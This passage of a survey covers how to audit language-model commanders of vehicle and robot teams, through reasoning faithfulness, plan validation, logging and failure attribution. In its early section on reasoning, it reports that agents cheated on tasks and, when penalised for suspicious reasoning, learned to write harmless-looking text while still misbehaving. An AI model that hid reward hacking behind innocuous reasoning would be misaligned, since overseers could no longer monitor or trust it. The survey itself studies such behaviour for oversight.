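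The training improved the detection of planted hints by about 35 points, on a scale that also penalises false alarms. It improved predictions by only about 2 points when the question was changed in more general ways. The improvement also didn't extend to hints against an answer, which is a significant gap for command, where many orders are given because a place should be avoided.

### Hard tasks and necessary reasoning

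Much of this evidence may not apply to tasks that are too hard for a model to do in one step. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its written reasoning may not affect the answer. On a harder task, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, which makes the text part of how it reaches the answer. Barez and colleagues, who are critics of relying on stated reasons, accept that this can happen. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which the reasoning of AI agents in training revealed that the agents were cheating on their tasks.

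Whether this applies to a commander depends on whether its task is hard in the relevant way. One test is to see if performance drops when the model can't write reasons. The poker study allows a rough comparison. Haiku matched the reference in 61.0% of decisions when it reasoned step by step and in 53.1% when the prompt forbade any text but the action. For Flash-Lite the figures were 56.9% and 55.9%. The written reasoning seems to have helped Haiku somewhat and Flash-Lite hardly at all. (DeepSeek-Reasoner writes its reasoning separately under any prompt, so it can't be compared in this way.)

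When writing out its reasoning helps a model, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation the model gets by producing more text before it answers, rather than from what the text says. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

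Models also correct mistakes without acknowledging them. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one. The planning puzzles were hard for the models Xu and colleagues tested, which usually wrote thousands of words or word fragments per puzzle. The final plans still sometimes differed from any plan reached in the reasoning.

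So the reply holds for some of the text some of the time. It gives us reason to think a given step is more likely to have had an effect, but it doesn't show that the stated steps include everything that affected the result. It is most convincing when nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. When Baker and colleagues penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

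Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that when an agent keeps notes between turns, an unsupported assumption can enter its memory and affect later decisions. They also warn against treating agreement between several attempts as confirmation, since the attempts may share the assumption. Their method has the agent find and repair unsupported steps before it acts. This should make the reasoning more logical, and it improved accuracy on most of their tests. But they call reasoning "faithful" when the evidence supports it, so a repaired explanation can be faithful in their sense without describing how the model reached its decision.

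A commander probably needs written reasons for some orders more than others. It shouldn't need any to attack a visible opponent a metre away, but it might need them to divide nine vehicles among several threats. An auditor could test this by rerunning the planner on the same reports without letting it write reasons. If an order stays the same, the planner didn't need the reasons to produce it. A changed order is harder to interpret, because a planner that has always written reasons may behave oddly when it can't.

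### A planner trained to sound like its teacher

Wang and colleagues' ground-vehicle planner learned to imitate an expert system's explanations, so its own explanations should sound as if it follows rules, whether or not it does.

A simpler case shows how a model's stated reasons can differ from its computation. Barez and colleagues describe a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", with other addition features. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. People explain addition this way, and the model's training data presumably included many such explanations.

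The commander's planner may lack information that its teacher, the expert system, uses. The expert system calculates a danger value for each allied vehicle by adding terms for nearby opponents and allies. These terms depend on distance, visibility and relative position, and for opponents also on relative velocity. The cost it assigns to an attack depends on the attacking vehicle's direction of movement. But Wang and colleagues say the situation report gives each vehicle's coordinates, team and status, and they don't mention speed or direction. Unless "status" includes them, a planner that writes "vehicle 2 is in danger" can't have calculated its teacher's danger value and must have learned some substitute, which nobody has identified.

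Even a report with all this information would leave the question open. Suppose each training example gives the reasons $r$ first and then the orders $u$, for a report $S$. Training on examples lowers

$$-\log p(r,u\mid S) = -\log p(r\mid S)\;-\;\log p(u\mid r,S)$$

The first term on the right falls as the planner gets better at writing its teacher's reasons. The second falls as it gets better at giving its teacher's orders when given those reasons. If the report is enough to determine the orders, the planner can minimize the second term by using the report and ignoring the reasons. If the reasons contain the conclusion, it can do equally well by taking the orders from them. Two planners that differed in this way would have the same loss and write the same text, but only the second would be acting on its reasons.

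To tell them apart, an auditor has to create situations in which they would behave differently. In one approach, described by Pres and colleagues, the auditor changes the fact presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The expert system can supply these cases too. Under one of its rules, a team's last vehicle retreats if more than one opponent remains, and that rule takes priority over the one for attacking a visible opponent within range.

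Suppose vehicle 3 is alone against two opponents, one of them visible and within range. The planner orders a retreat, with the stated reason that vehicle 3 is the last of its team. The auditor then adds an undamaged ally at the far end of the arena. The retreat rule no longer applies, so the expert system would attack. If the planner still orders a retreat, either the stated reason didn't produce the first order, or another cause was enough without it and the explanation omitted it. The explanation was incomplete at best, even if retreating was good tactics in both cases.

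The auditor can also change the reasons and leave the report alone. Barez and colleagues note that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer might only reflect confusion. The auditor can partly address this by having the expert system supply the reasons for a slightly different report, in which vehicle 3 should attack, and inserting them in the style the planner learned from. The text would look familiar, but it would conflict with the report in a way that the training examples presumably never did.

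If vehicle 3 then attacks, the reasons influence the orders; if it does what the original report calls for, they are closer to commentary. The result could easily differ between action types. Lure and Intercept, for example, require two vehicles to coordinate, and the planner might use its written reasons to match their roles but choose simple attacks directly from the report. An auditor who knew this could give the reasons more weight for some orders than for others.

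## What structured orders let a checker verify

An auditor can check whether vehicle 3 had enough charge to reach the north exit and whether another vehicle had orders to be in the same spot, even if they never find out why the planner sent vehicle 3 there. How much a plan validator can check depends on how the commander writes its orders and which rules somebody has written down.

### Why fixed fields are easier to check than prose

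Suppose a commander writes "go and help the one by the exit". A person who has followed the game might understand this, but a program would have to work out which vehicle should go, which one needs help and which exit the commander meant. If the order is (3, Support, (14, 10)) instead, the program can look up vehicle 3, check that Support is an allowed action and test whether (14, 10) is inside the arena.

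Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, argues that everyday language is a poor way to command machines. Most words have several meanings, and listeners use shared context to choose between them. A programming language gives each expression one meaning and makes the programmer spell out everything the machine needs. Armies reduce ambiguity by using standard formats for orders and requiring the receiver to read an order back. They have also worked on "battle management languages", which are meant to be unambiguous enough for software to interpret. Freestone accepts language models for low-stakes work such as summarising, but recommends against using them for tasks that involve a lot of trust or autonomous decisions.

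Structured orders answer part of this objection, since the executor no longer has to interpret a sentence. But the language model still has to turn words into fields, and Freestone expects intent to get lost in that kind of translation.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that turns spoken orders for a team of drones into structured ones. The model fills in an action from a list of 13, a drone or group of drones from another list, any further details, and its confidence. With clear synthetic speech, it got both the action and the drone right 70.5% of the time. Many errors came from misheard words, such as "too" for "two". The model also confused "abort" with "suspend" when the operator used a phrase like "stop what you are doing". Aborting brings the drone home or lands it, while suspending leaves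 it hovering. Both orders are legal for a drone in flight, so checking the order alone can't reveal that the model chose the wrong one.

A word in a structured field can still be imprecise. The list of action types that Wang and colleagues published for their ground-vehicle commander has six names and ends in an ellipsis. The expert system that trained the commander also uses Contain, which isn't among the six. Someone writing a checker from the paper wouldn't know whether to accept Contain, or even an invented action such as Flank. Wang and colleagues give the conditions under which the expert system chose each action, but they don't define what a vehicle needs to carry one out or what should be true afterwards.

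Ameri and colleagues use a fixed list of actions, and their model marks anything unclear as unknown. They also make the allowed actions depend on the drone's condition, so a drone on the ground can't accept an order to land.

### What makes a plan valid

A plan validator needs definitions of this kind for every action. Researchers often write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One PDDL file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and each action's preconditions and effects. A second describes the starting situation and the goal.

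Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition. A planning task is

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of actions, $s_0$ is the starting state and $G$ contains the states that count as success. The function $\gamma$ gives the state that results from taking an action in a particular state. It is undefined if the action's preconditions don't hold there. A plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_T \rangle$ is valid if

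$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t) \ \text{ is defined for every } t = 1, \dots, T, \quad\text{and}\quad s_T \in G$$

So every action has to be possible at the moment it comes up, and the last state has to satisfy the goal.

The usual program for checking this is VAL, from 2004. It takes each action in turn, tests its preconditions in the current state, and updates the state with its effects. It then compares the final state with the goal, as *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes. *SCOPE* (2026) corrects failed plans using details from the validator's report that an auditor would also want: the number of the failing action, the conditions it violated and the goals that remain unmet.

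Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one, because the checker follows a single path through the states. For the basic form of PDDL, *PDDL2.1* (2011) notes that a program can validate a plan simply by simulating it. Formal verification can reduce the risk of errors in the validator itself. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness, although the proof doesn't cover the code that reads in the files. The validator's results matched VAL's in every test, and it never took more than a second.

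The definition above treats the plan as one sequence of actions. A team acts in parallel, so its checker also needs rules about combinations of orders. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) requires

$$\|\xi_i(t) - \xi_j(t)\| \ge d_{\min}$$

for every pair of robots $i$ and $j$ at every time $t$, where $\xi_i(t)$ is robot $i$'s planned position. If two paths come too close, the verifier gives the planner the time and place of the conflict. Other rules set limits that have to hold throughout the plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tests every state along the way against written safety conditions, using facts such as which objects are hot and how near the robot is to a person.

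### Three robots and a heavy crate

In this invented example, three robots make deliveries in an office building. The specification has five rules:

- A robot can move only to a neighbouring room, and each move uses 5% of its battery.
- A robot can pick up an item in the same room if it is carrying nothing, and can put down whatever it is carrying.
- The hall has room for one robot.
- Every battery must stay at or above 20%.
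- At the end, the books must be in the library, the parcel in the office and the crate of water in the dining room.

Each robot starts in the same room as its item, with its battery at 50%. The storeroom, mailroom, library and office all open onto the hall, while the kitchen has its own door to the dining room. The commander issues these orders, and all the orders in a step happen at once:

| Step | Robot 1 (storeroom) | Robot 2 (mailroom) | Robot 3 (kitchen) |
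|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up books | Pick up parcel | Pick up crate |
| 2 | Move to hall | Move to hall | Move to dining room |
| 3 | Move to library | Move to office | Put down crate |
| 4 | Put down books | Put down parcel | Wait |

The checker runs all six kinds of test, even if one fails.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Every order has the right fields | Pass |
| The robots, rooms, items and actions all exist | Pass |
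| Each robot can carry out its own order when the time comes | Pass |
| The orders don't conflict with each other | Fail at step 2, with robots 1 and 2 both in the hall |
| The batteries stay above the limit | Pass, with a lowest level of 40% |
| The final state satisfies the goal | Pass |

Each order is fine alone, so the checker has to consider the two together to find the conflict. The commander can fix it by holding robot 2 back for two steps. A one-step delay would also pass, because this checker looks only at positions after each step, but then robot 1 would be leaving the hall just as robot 2 came in. *CoTAMP* (2026), which plans for pairs of four-legged robots, has the same limit at its planning stage, where it checks for collisions and secure footing at the start and end of each step and leaves the movement in between to a later stage.

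The corrected plan is still faulty because the crate weighs 12 kg and robot 3 can lift only 8 kg. The specification doesn't include weight, so the checker accepts the order and moves the crate in its model of the building. It then confirms that the water has reached the dining room, even though the real robot would still be in the kitchen.

Adding a precondition that an item can't weigh more than the robot can lift would stop the plan at step 1, but someone has to think of it first. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) warns that a specification may omit constraints that people take for granted. Weight could easily be omitted this way, since people who move crates rarely write down that crates are heavy.

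Published checks have similar gaps. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) discloses one in one of its 44 test cases. The checker confirms that the plan uses the right robots and gives them the right number of different destinations, but it doesn't compare those destinations with the coordinates in the user's request. A plan could therefore send every robot to the wrong place and still pass.

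### How HIVE checks a plan

In Anne and colleagues' HIVE system, a language model commands up to 2,000 units in a simulated battle. The human player describes a strategy in ordinary words, and the model turns it into a plan. Anne and colleagues published the full instructions for writing these plans, so readers can work out what the system's checks cover.

A plan is a series of numbered steps. Each step lists its prerequisites (the steps that must finish first), gives an objective, such as reaching a position, and divides the units into groups. Each group has a list of unit numbers, a target position and a behaviour tree, which is a tree of conditions and actions that a unit checks in a fixed order to decide what to do. One group in a bridge-defence plan might consist of units 0 to 38, with the target (45, 252) and the tree for close-range attack. Under that tree, a unit attacks an opponent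 if one is within reach. Otherwise it approaches the nearest opponent it can see, or heads for the target position if it sees none.

Anne and colleagues wrote the five available trees by hand. The model chooses among them and can specify which types of opponent a tree applies to, but it can't create new trees. This gives HIVE a closed vocabulary, which the ground-vehicle commander's published list lacks.

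The parser, the program that reads the plan, rejects anything that has faulty grammar or refers to a unit number or tree name that doesn't exist. A step is also invalid if it puts a unit in more than one group. HIVE doesn't run an invalid plan or ask the model for another.

These checks cover the first two of the six tests above and part of the fourth. The rule about groups applies within a single step, but several steps can be active at once, so the published checks wouldn't stop two active steps from giving the same archer different targets. A unit that never receives an order stands still, so a valid plan can leave half the army idle. Units can't enter water, but Anne and colleagues don't mention a check that a target is on land.

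A valid plan could still be a bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the nine models in the main test, wrote only one invalid plan in 50 but won 19 games. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out shortly before publication, won 26.) When Anne and colleagues varied the size of the armies, many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's games ended in ties because its plans left gaps in the line and some units on each side were left waiting in different places.

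A stricter validator could have caught some of these problems, but it couldn't have guaranteed a win. The function $\gamma$ gives one next state for each action, but in a battle the next state also depends on the opponent. A checker can verify that every group can reach its bridge. To learn whether the group will hold the bridge, the designers have to simulate the plan against a particular opponent, and the result may not apply to other opponents.

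The parser also ignores the model's explanation, because HIVE's instructions require comments to stay outside the plan. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that there were ten bridges, five on one river and four on the other. It then divided the army into nine groups, one for each real bridge, and won. The false count did no harm here, but the parser would have accepted the same plan with any explanation.

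### How often language models write valid plans

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used validation to test whether language models can plan. They prepared 50 tasks in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL model. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. Ten tasks had no solution.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in 1,800 runs. They used six prompting methods in an offline version, where the model had to submit a complete plan or declare the task impossible. They also tested three agent designs in an online version, where the agent acted one step at a time. The agent could request the current state at any time, but its first impossible action ended the run.

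| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 31 (77.5%) | 16 (40%) |
| Runs that recognised an unsolvable task | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

GPT-4o had the best result in both versions. Its drop from 77.5% offline to 40% online is odd, because the online version is never harder. An agent can get the full task with four queries, write a complete plan and then carry it out, all within the call limit. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, but this can't fully explain the drop, since the offline planners couldn't check the state at all and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan. A commander that issues new orders every few seconds might do the same, although these tasks had no teammates or opponents.

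Of the failed offline plans for solvable tasks, 89% contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold, an error that a validator can catch before anything moves. When another copy of the model reviewed each proposed action, impossible actions still ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer. The researchers recommend using a validator instead, though they don't know whether the agents would recover after it rejected an action.

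Impossible tasks are harder to check, because a validator can reject every plan the model offers without proving that no valid plan exists. The models recognised unsolvable tasks in only 8.9% of runs, and over half of the offline successes came from a single task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. A commander that behaved this way would nearly always issue orders, even when the mission was impossible.

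All four models are old, and none had been trained for long reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because the prompting methods were designed for models without such training. Newer models plan much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new PDDL tasks and checked every plan with VAL.

| Planner | Tasks solved, out of 360 | With all names replaced by random strings |
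|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 77.5%, because many of the tasks were far larger, with up to 477 blocks to stack. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for almost a third of the tasks, so the need for a validator hasn't gone away. (The validator has to check the submitted plan, since models sometimes lose a valid one during their reasoning.)

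The study has no results on unsolvable tasks. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports some, but it has no formal model to check each action against. GPT-5 was the most reliable of the models it tested. The models were far better at detecting an explicit contradiction in their instructions than at detecting that necessary information was missing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the researchers removed a tool the task required.

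The closest evidence for teams comes from *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), in which six models controlled ten simulated drones. The models acted by calling functions with fixed fields, and software checked the fields of every call. Even with these checks, GPT-5.2, the most successful model at arranging the drones in a star, did so in only 60% of runs.

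In another mission, the drones collected readings from ground sensors. The model then had to turn on the irrigation if the average humidity was too low or the temperature too high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to leave the irrigation off when it was needed.

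A checker would need different tests for these two errors. An unnecessary call to irrigate has all the right fields, but the checker would reject it if the rule were a precondition of the action. When the model wrongly leaves the irrigation off, there is no bad order to reject, so only a test of the final state against the goal would find the mistake.

### When the model writes the rules instead

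A language model can also describe the problem and leave conventional software to decide what to do. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this using the model as a "formalizer". The model writes the PDDL files, and a planner finds a plan that is valid according to them. This partly answers Freestone's objection, because ordinary language plays no part after the files are written.

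The files may describe the wrong problem. In *SokoBench* (2026), where models wrote PDDL for puzzles about pushing boxes, some files had correct syntax but didn't represent the given puzzle. A planner can solve such a file correctly, and a validator that uses the same file will approve the plan.

Huang and colleagues found a subtler version of this in buildings whose layout the models didn't know. In one condition, they instructed the models to fill the gaps with assumptions and gave them statistics, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The models treated these statistics almost as facts in the PDDL they wrote. Basic PDDL can't express probability, so a likely door and an observed door look the same in the file. An auditor therefore needs a specification that someone other than the model has checked, and a record of which facts the model observed and which it assumed.

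A model can also write a policy instead of a description. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) has models write programs that choose actions directly or guide a planner's search. The programmer nstehr, in *LLM Driven RTS Doctrine*, goes further in limiting what the model can write. In this player for a strategy game, the language model never gives an order. It sets numbers between 0 and 1 for priorities such as aggression and infantry, along with a few squad sizes and preferred unit types, and ordinary code turns these settings into rules. An infantry weight of 0.6 becomes a limit of 15 basic infantry, since the code scales the limit from 8 to 20:

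$$8 + 0.6 \times (20 - 8) = 15.2$$

The game then trains another soldier only if there are fewer than 15, the player can afford one, and a barracks is free to train it. An auditor can read exactly why the game did or didn't train a soldier. Under these rules, though, the model can't direct individual units, which is most of what a commander does. The rules also don't show why the model chose 0.6. The model writes a short rationale next to the numbers, but the code that builds the rules doesn't use it, and the model could have written the same rationale next to 0.5.

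A validator leaves the same question open for ordinary plans. In the three-robot example, the commander resolved the conflict in the hall by making robot 2 wait. Making robot 1 wait would also have satisfied every rule and reached the goal in six steps, so the validator's approval can't explain the commander's choice. The commander might have treated the parcel as less urgent than the books, or it might always hold back whichever robot comes second in the list. The auditor would need an intervention test to find out which.

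## Tracing what the team did back to an order

If vehicle 3 was ordered to drive to (14, 10) and hit a wall at (9, 8), an auditor can't explain the crash just by knowing that the order was valid and which line of the report led to it. The commander never chose (9, 8), so the auditor has to look at how the order was turned into wheel movements.

### One order, many actions

In the ground-vehicle system of Wang and colleagues, the executor drives each vehicle towards its waypoint in simulation steps of 0.1 seconds. If a game lasts the full 2,000 steps and all five vehicles survive, the team takes 10,000 actions, counting one per vehicle per step. The commander takes about 15 seconds per decision, so it has time for about 13 rounds of five orders, or 65 in total. That is one order for about every 150 actions. A log of the orders would record every command but omit nearly everything the vehicles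 did.

Some of the actions didn't come from the commander at all. Wang and colleagues define a driving rate, $R_{\text{drv}}$, as the share of the team's actions that originated from the decision model. They don't report it, but they do report a "decision gain index", $I_{\text{drv}}$, which is the survival share $R_S$ divided by the driving rate. The driving rate is therefore

$$R_{\text{drv}} = \frac{R_S}{I_{\text{drv}}}$$

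For the full commander, this gives about 69% (0.90/1.30) against the rule-based opponent and about 65% (0.86/1.32) against the learned one. Roughly a third of the actions came from another source. These estimates use averages over ten experiments, so the share in any single game could have been quite different.

Wang and colleagues don't identify the other source. They introduce the driving rate because the model doesn't make a decision at every step, but the steps between decisions can't all count as undriven, because 13 decisions in 2,000 steps would then give a rate below 1%. The rate presumably also counts steps as driven when a vehicle was still carrying out an earlier order. A vehicle with no order may have followed some default behaviour.

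If the simulated clock kept running while the models worked, slow models should have left the vehicles without orders for longer. The same division gives a driving rate for every version of the commander:

| Version | Seconds per decision, rule-based opponent | Driving rate | Seconds per decision, learned opponent | Driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no expert training | 26.4 | 57% | 33.5 | 59% |
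| Two models, no expert training | 24.8 | 65% | 29.4 | 69% |
| One model, expert training | 17.8 | 75% | 20.8 | 66% |
| Full commander | 15.4 | 69% | 14.5 | 65% |

The slowest version drove the smallest share of the actions against both opponents, but faster versions did not always drive a larger share. Against the learned opponent, the full commander was twice as fast as the untrained pair of models but drove a slightly smaller share.

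The gain index is also an awkward target for anyone who cares about auditing. The driving rate is in its denominator, so the index rises when the commander drives a smaller share of the actions. A commander that drove 10% of the actions and kept the same survival share of 0.86 would have an index of 8.6.

A computer security study gives a better idea of how much an executor can matter. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) divide the defence of a simulated network between two controllers. Every five steps, a planner picks one part of the network to defend. At every step, an executor places a decoy there, disconnects a machine, or does nothing. So the executor can receive an order to defend part 4 and do nothing for all five steps.

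On a network of 1,010 machines, the language model Llama-3.3-70B first served as the planner, with an executor trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker gained a new foothold in 11.75% of steps. When Llama also did the executor's job, the figure fell to 1.00%. The planning model and its instructions for choosing a target stayed the same, though the planner's choices may have changed because the attack unfolded differently.

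Oddly, in the results table from Doppalapudi and colleagues, three different planning models paired with the trained executor had identical scores on this network, to two decimal places, on all three measures of defence. The models may always have chosen the same parts of the network, or they may have chosen different parts and the executor's behaviour made the choice irrelevant. In the second case, a log of the planner's orders would be of very little use in explaining how the network was defended. The researchers leave the analysis of both controllers' decisions to future work.

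### Orders based on old pictures

A slow commander also makes it easy to match an action with the wrong report. Let $L$ be the time from taking a picture to delivering the order based on it. If the commander takes its next picture as soon as it delivers an order, each order stays in force for another $L$, so the information behind any action is between $L$ and $2L$ old. For the ground vehicles, that is 15 to 30 seconds. An opponent at top speed can cross the 1-metre attack radius in half a second.

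Suppose the camera takes a picture at 30 seconds that shows vehicle 2 outnumbered. Vehicle 2's opponents leave at 40 seconds. At 45 seconds, vehicle 3 receives an order to support vehicle 2, and the commander starts work on a new picture. The new report describes vehicle 2 as safe, but at 58 seconds vehicle 3 is still driving to help because its next order won't arrive until 60 seconds.

At 58 seconds in the log, vehicle 3 is driving to the aid of a vehicle that is safe according to the latest report. The planner correctly used the report it had, and the fault was the delay, but an auditor who looks up this moment could easily conclude that the planner ignored its report. A poor order can also look sensible if the situation has changed to suit it by the time it arrives.

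Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the simulation waited for the models. If it did, each order was based on the current picture when it arrived, and most of this problem disappears. Outside a simulator, opponents would keep acting while the models produced their orders.

This is easy to fix. Each order should carry the identifier of the report behind it, and the log should record when the camera took the picture, when the vehicle received the order and when a new order replaced it. In the network defence system, the step number links each action to the planner's choice. The planner chooses at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, so an action at step 23 always belongs to the choice made at step 20.

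### Harm from orders that were each fine

Even when every action matches an order, there may be no single order to blame. Suppose vehicles 1, 2 and 3 guard an exit, and one guard is enough. The commander sends vehicle 1 to help an ally, vehicle 2 to intercept an opponent and vehicle 3 to watch another exit. Each order alone would have been harmless, but together they leave the first exit unguarded, and the team loses.

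*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks that cause harm by combining actions that were each authorised. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader point that when an organisation deploys several language-model agents, the group may be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

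Researchers who study failures need a definition of the responsible step, and cases like the open exit are hard on the usual one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, start with a failed run $\tau$ and write $Z(\tau)=1$ for failure and 0 for success. They imagine replacing the mistaken action of agent $i$ at time $t$ with a correct one and letting the later actions adjust, which gives a new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

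$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In the open-exit case, correcting any one of the three orders would have saved the team, so all three are decisive. Picking the earliest would be arbitrary, and it isn't possible here because the commander issued all three at once. The definition has the opposite problem when two faults are each enough to lose the game. If the commander leaves both the north and south exits open, closing only one doesn't help, so neither order is decisive.

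*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the blame in such cases using Shapley values, from game theory, which it estimates by changing steps and rerunning. A step's Shapley value is the difference that correcting it makes, averaged over every possible sequence of correcting the faulty steps one by one. Each of the three orders that emptied the exit gets a third of the blame, and each of the two open exits gets half. This seems fair, though a figure of one third is less useful to an engineer than knowing that nobody had told the planner to keep a guard at the exit.

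Vehicles may also influence one another without going through the commander. In some teams trained by reinforcement learning, members exchange numerical messages that only their own networks can use. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, point out that people can't recover the meaning of such messages, and propose a format that software can decode into entities, attributes and values. If vehicle 2 warns vehicle 3 directly and vehicle 3 turns back, the commander's log contains an order to advance but no reason for the retreat. A decoded message would supply a likely reason, but an investigator would still have to change or block the message to find out whether it made vehicle 3 turn back.

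### Experiments on finding the responsible step

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can find the fault in a failed run by reading its log. The runs come from groups of language-model agents that answer questions using the web or fix software, so they differ quite a bit from the runs of a team of vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues built the first such dataset, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled these by discussion. The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake.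 The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On failures from a single carefully designed system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is by definition easier than naming the step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, an agent may act many times in a run, so an answer can have the right agent but the wrong step. With five agents and 50 steps, a random guess would pick the right agent about 20% of the time and the right step about 2% of the time.

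Part of the difficulty was the log. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but leaves out the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from such a log. They collected 220 new failures from three systems, with every input recorded, and gave a language-model agent different amounts of information about them:

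| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and system details | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| All of these, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The extra logging nearly doubled accuracy in identifying the step. The ability to rerun the system added only three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 failures. A designer who can't provide both should log the inputs first. In all these tests, the model had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy in identifying the step fell to 26.1% with the full log and 27.6% with reruns. An investigator of a lost battle usually won't have a correct answer either, because nobody knows what the right orders would have been.

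The models that Chen and colleagues tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But the gap between agent and step accuracy has persisted. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, yet all the methods it compares were markedly worse at finding the step than the agent.

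Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels themselves. *DoVer* (2025) examines 14 Who&When failures with uncertain labels. GPT-4o matched the labelled step in 24% of them and the newer GPT-5 in only 7%. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but it could also be because a better model disagrees with doubtful labels more often.

The two datasets define the responsible step differently. Suppose the report misplaces vehicle 2, and a checker that compares reports with the image misses the mistake. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the report is to blame if correcting it would have saved the team, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both answers can be useful, since one points to the vision model and the other to the checker. An audit should therefore choose its definition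 before anyone starts reading.

Both definitions assume that one agent acts at a time, but five vehicles and their opponents all move at once. When a single planner writes every order, the agent responsible at the level of command is always the planner. A commander needs to know whether the failure was in the report, the planner, the executor or something that overrode them. No published accuracy figure covers identifying the stage that failed.

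### A record that someone could rerun

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete record doesn't establish why a run failed, since the same record may fit several explanations. To choose between them, an investigator has to change something and rerun, and whether that is possible depends on what the log contains. A commander's log would need at least the following, illustrated here with invented examples.

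| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The overhead image from 30.0 seconds | Nobody can check the report |
| Situation report | The full text that the planner received | A fault in perception looks like one in planning |
| Prompt and memory | Standing instructions and any earlier turns | The rerun starts from a different input |
| Model version | The exact weights, after fine-tuning | The rerun may test another model |
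| Sampling settings | Temperature and random seed | Chance differences look like effects |
| Model output and orders | The stated reasons, then (3, Support, (14, 10)), received at 45.2 seconds | Nobody knows which order was in force |
| Executor state | Position, speed, route and current order at every step | Nobody can find where vehicle 3 left its route |
| Overrides | Collision avoidance turned vehicle 3 left at 51.3 seconds | The commander gets the blame for the turn |

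The record should also include messages between vehicles and orders that a validator rejected. Chen and colleagues captured much of the language-model part automatically, using a small program between the agents and the model that copied every request and response without any change to the agents. The executor needs its own logging, because a vehicle that swerves to avoid a collision doesn't send a request to a language model.

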